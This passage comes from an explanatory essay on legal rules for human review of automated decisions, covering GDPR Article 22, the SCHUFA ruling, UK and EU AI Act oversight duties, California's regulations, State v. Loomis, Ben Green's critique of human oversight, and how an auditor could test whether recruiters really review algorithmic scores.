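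The distinction between automated and human decisions is also a poor guide to risk. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that many risks of discrimination are similar for both, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to limit their own responsibility.

### Solely automated decisions in the European Union

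Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law's preamble gives the examples of online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation can make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

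Regulators still enforce the article. According to the National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a European data protection authority imposed a substantial fine on a company that had deactivated the accounts of people who earned money through its platform. Software had flagged them for suspected fraud or low ratings. This was an easy case because nobody had reviewed the flagged accounts. The company can still appeal.

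The Spanish authority, the AEPD, considered a case closer to ordinary recruitment. A company planned to have software score and rank CVs, and promised that a human would always make the final decision. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that the authority said this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion that the software has not predetermined. The AEPD issued its warning before the company introduced the tool, so the case offers no evidence of how recruiters would have behaved.

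### When the score itself is the decision

The leading European case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

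The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruled that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

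Article 22 of the GDPR still covers a score when a loan officer makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. This makes it harder to avoid the article by having a person sign off on each decision. However, the finding that low scores almost always led to refusal only measures how often officers agreed with the score, and officers who read every file carefully might also refuse almost everyone with a low score. The Court did not explain how to tell reliance on a score from independent agreement with it.

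The ruling also concerned an outside agency that sent its scores to someone else. An employer that runs its own ranking software is responsible for both the rank and the rejection, so the main question is still whether a person took a real part in the decision.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied in full since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't qualify.

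The same section requires less of the intelligence services. The equivalent rules don't apply to their decisions if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the result. A process would meet that condition even if the official who could have overridden a score never opened the file. The wording Parliament chose for employers seems to require more than an unused opportunity.

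An employer that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. Unless sensitive data such as health or ethnicity are involved, it can usually automate decisions if it informs applicants, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that employers may choose between involving people consistently and providing these safeguards. British law therefore does not require most employers to have someone examine each file before rejecting an applicant. Green objects to relying on review after a decision, because many people lack the knowledge or means to request it, and the harm may already have occurred.

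DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) summarises the regulator's finding that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions that were in practice solely automated. The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A recruiter could have all of these and still not read the CV, although the regulator also expects her to be actively involved.

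The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that, under the ICO's updated guidance, a reviewer must also understand the basis of the automated result. The ICO consulted on a draft in spring 2026 and is preparing a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

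### The European law that names automation bias

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems even when a person makes the final decision, so an employer can't avoid the Act by adding a reviewer. These systems include those for analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

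Neither article requires a recruiter to open a CV. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no similar requirement for hiring or credit.

The duty concerning automation bias offers less protection than its wording suggests. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors led people to open more pages but did not significantly improve their choices. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and neglects design and working context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but not whether a recruiter has it in mind when she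 sees a grade.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date for uses such as hiring and credit.

### California's reviewer and Wisconsin's judge

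California comes closest to describing the review itself. The state privacy agency's regulations, in force since January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part of them. To stay outside this part, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. A reviewer who looks only at the score would clearly fail the test, but the regulations don't specify how much analysis is enough.

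American criminal courts have relied more on the judge's discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required the score to come with a list of concerns about the tool, and said the score could inform parts of a sentence but not determine them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

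Green finds this reasoning contradictory. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in showing it to a judge if it may not change any. On a more charitable reading of the ruling, a score could tip a close case without being decisive on its own. But a judge's assurance that she would have passed the same sentence without the score is nearly impossible to check in a single case. In Green and Chen's experiment on bail and loans, people did not seem to notice that a score had changed their priorities.

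### One recruiter under each test

Suppose that software ranks 400 applicants. A recruiter spends 20 seconds on each CV with the rank beside it, which takes her two hours and 13 minutes in all. She may override any result but seldom does. The rules would probably apply to her as follows:

| Rule | What matters | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether she reaches her own conclusion or merely approves the rank | Uncertain: she has authority, but her speed and constant agreement count against the employer |
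| SCHUFA ruling | Whether the employer draws strongly on an outside company's score | The score may itself be the decision if low-scoring applicants almost never get through |
| UK rules | Whether her involvement is meaningful, given the role of profiling | Uncertain: if it isn't, the employer must normally add safeguards but can keep the software |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Whether she can understand and override the system, and has training and support | The duties apply in any case, and neither article sets a minimum reading time |
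| California's regulations | Whether she analyses the rank together with other relevant information | Depends on whether 20 seconds with a CV counts as analysis |

The *Loomis* ruling does not apply to hiring, but its reasoning would favour the employer, because the recruiter has discretion and could say she would have rejected the same people anyway.

Spending twenty seconds on each CV doesn't prove that a reviewer defers to the ranking, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about that long when they had no AI. At 240 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed, she could read about 80 words in that time, which may be enough to notice a missing licence but not to assess a work history. If she stops after the first 100 of 400 applicants, the lack of review is clearer, because the employer has rejected the other 300 on the ranking alone.

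A recruiter's low override rate does not prove that she is failing to examine the applications. Green notes that some guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose the software is right about 380 of 400 applicants, and the employer tells the recruiter to override at least 40 results so that her role looks meaningful. To meet that target, she must replace 20 correct results with wrong ones, even if she finds all 20 errors.

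### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green criticises the vagueness of "meaningful", but his more basic objection is that people cannot do what these policies assume, even when they have real authority. They tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, explanations do not reliably help them, and training does not eliminate automation bias. He also draws on the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Organisations adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check its work, which may be harder than doing the original task.

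Green argues that a duty of oversight can do harm by making a bad tool acceptable, which lets an agency put off fixing or dropping it. If an agency distrusts an algorithm's accuracy, or the algorithm omits something essential to the decision, the agency should change it or stop using it instead of counting on staff to make up for the flaw.

The reviewer can also be blamed for the system's errors. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the human investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks responsibility lay mainly with those who sold and adopted the system. Similarly, Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics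 raised its limitations.

Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. A government agency would have to justify in writing its choice to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, and show that the proposed oversight works, before using it. Some uses would be prohibited however well people supervised them. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide without the algorithm if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, but a reliable algorithm could do most of the decision-making if little discretion is needed.

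Green proposes that when people will make decisions with an algorithm, developers should first test the two together in experiments with lay people and then with practitioners. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. In 2022, Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment.

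### A duty with evidence, time and authority behind it

Supporters of human review can reply that Green's evidence mostly concerns reviewers working under poor conditions. Many experiments gave people the same facts as the algorithm, no useful feedback and only a few minutes. A law that merely tells such people to be responsible will probably achieve little, just as the notice of responsibility achieved little in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment. A duty could instead guarantee reviewers access to the full file, enough time to read it and the power to change the result without penalty.

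Bainbridge's irony is also less of a problem if the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks, because she then needs only to recognise the cases in which that information matters, not to predict better than the algorithm on average. The child welfare teams in the Colorado trial, which was published three years after Green's article, seem to have recognised such cases.

No experiment described so far compared a bare duty of review with one backed by time, evidence and authority, so the benefit of the fuller duty is a reasonable guess. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made results worse when they overrode the algorithm, even though they had authority and extra information. Even if the reply is right, much of Green's case stands, because nobody can know that a duty is backed by evidence until someone has tested the reviewers.

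Green accepts that better design might improve oversight, but says it is an open question how much. He would still object to some tools even if people supervised them perfectly. Flawless checking of a facial recognition system would make its matches more accurate, but it would not resolve the objection that the police should not have such a system.

A weakness of his proposal is that experiments may not show how practitioners will use a tool at work. Experiments with lay people are quick and cheap, but participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed recommendations far more readily than the admissions officers responded to their scores. An agency could reject a useful tool because online volunteers misused it, or adopt a harmful one because practitioners were more careful in a laboratory than they would be at work. A randomised trial in the office, like those in Wisconsin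 and Colorado, would be more informative, but it means using the tool on real people before anyone has shown that the oversight works.

### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor who wants to know whether review is real could use planted errors, as Kupfer and colleagues suggest for training, but would also need invented applicants with sound scores. The result to look for is

share of wrong scores overridden − share of sound scores overridden

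Suppose the recruiter overrides 12 of 20 wrong scores and 2 of 20 sound ones. Her result is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Someone who approves everything gets 0, and someone who overrides at random gets about 0 on average, so a reviewer can't expect to improve her result by changing scores only to look independent. Twenty wrong scores give only a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for her catch rate is about 36 to 81 per cent, and 100 wrong scores would narrow it to about 50 to 70 per cent. As in training, some of the planted scores should be too low.

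Logs of pages opened and time spent are easier to collect. They can show which CVs a recruiter never opened, but they can't prove that she read the others.

The auditor could also compare overrides with later outcomes. Because of the selective labels problem, this check is most useful where someone records the outcome for everyone, as hospitals did for the children in Colorado.

None of the European, British or Californian provisions described here expressly requires planted errors, records of reading time or a comparison of overrides with outcomes. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, so a regulator could ask an employer for proof, but the employer has considerable freedom in choosing what to offer. British ministers have the power to define meaningful involvement and could use it to set a more exact standard.

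The AI Act will require organisations to monitor high-risk systems and to keep their automatically generated logs for at least six months. Such a log might record the grade and the final decision without recording whether anyone opened the CV. Six months is also too short to check many outcomes. An employer may need a year or more to find out whether a new employee is good at the job, and could by then have deleted the record of the software's recommendation.
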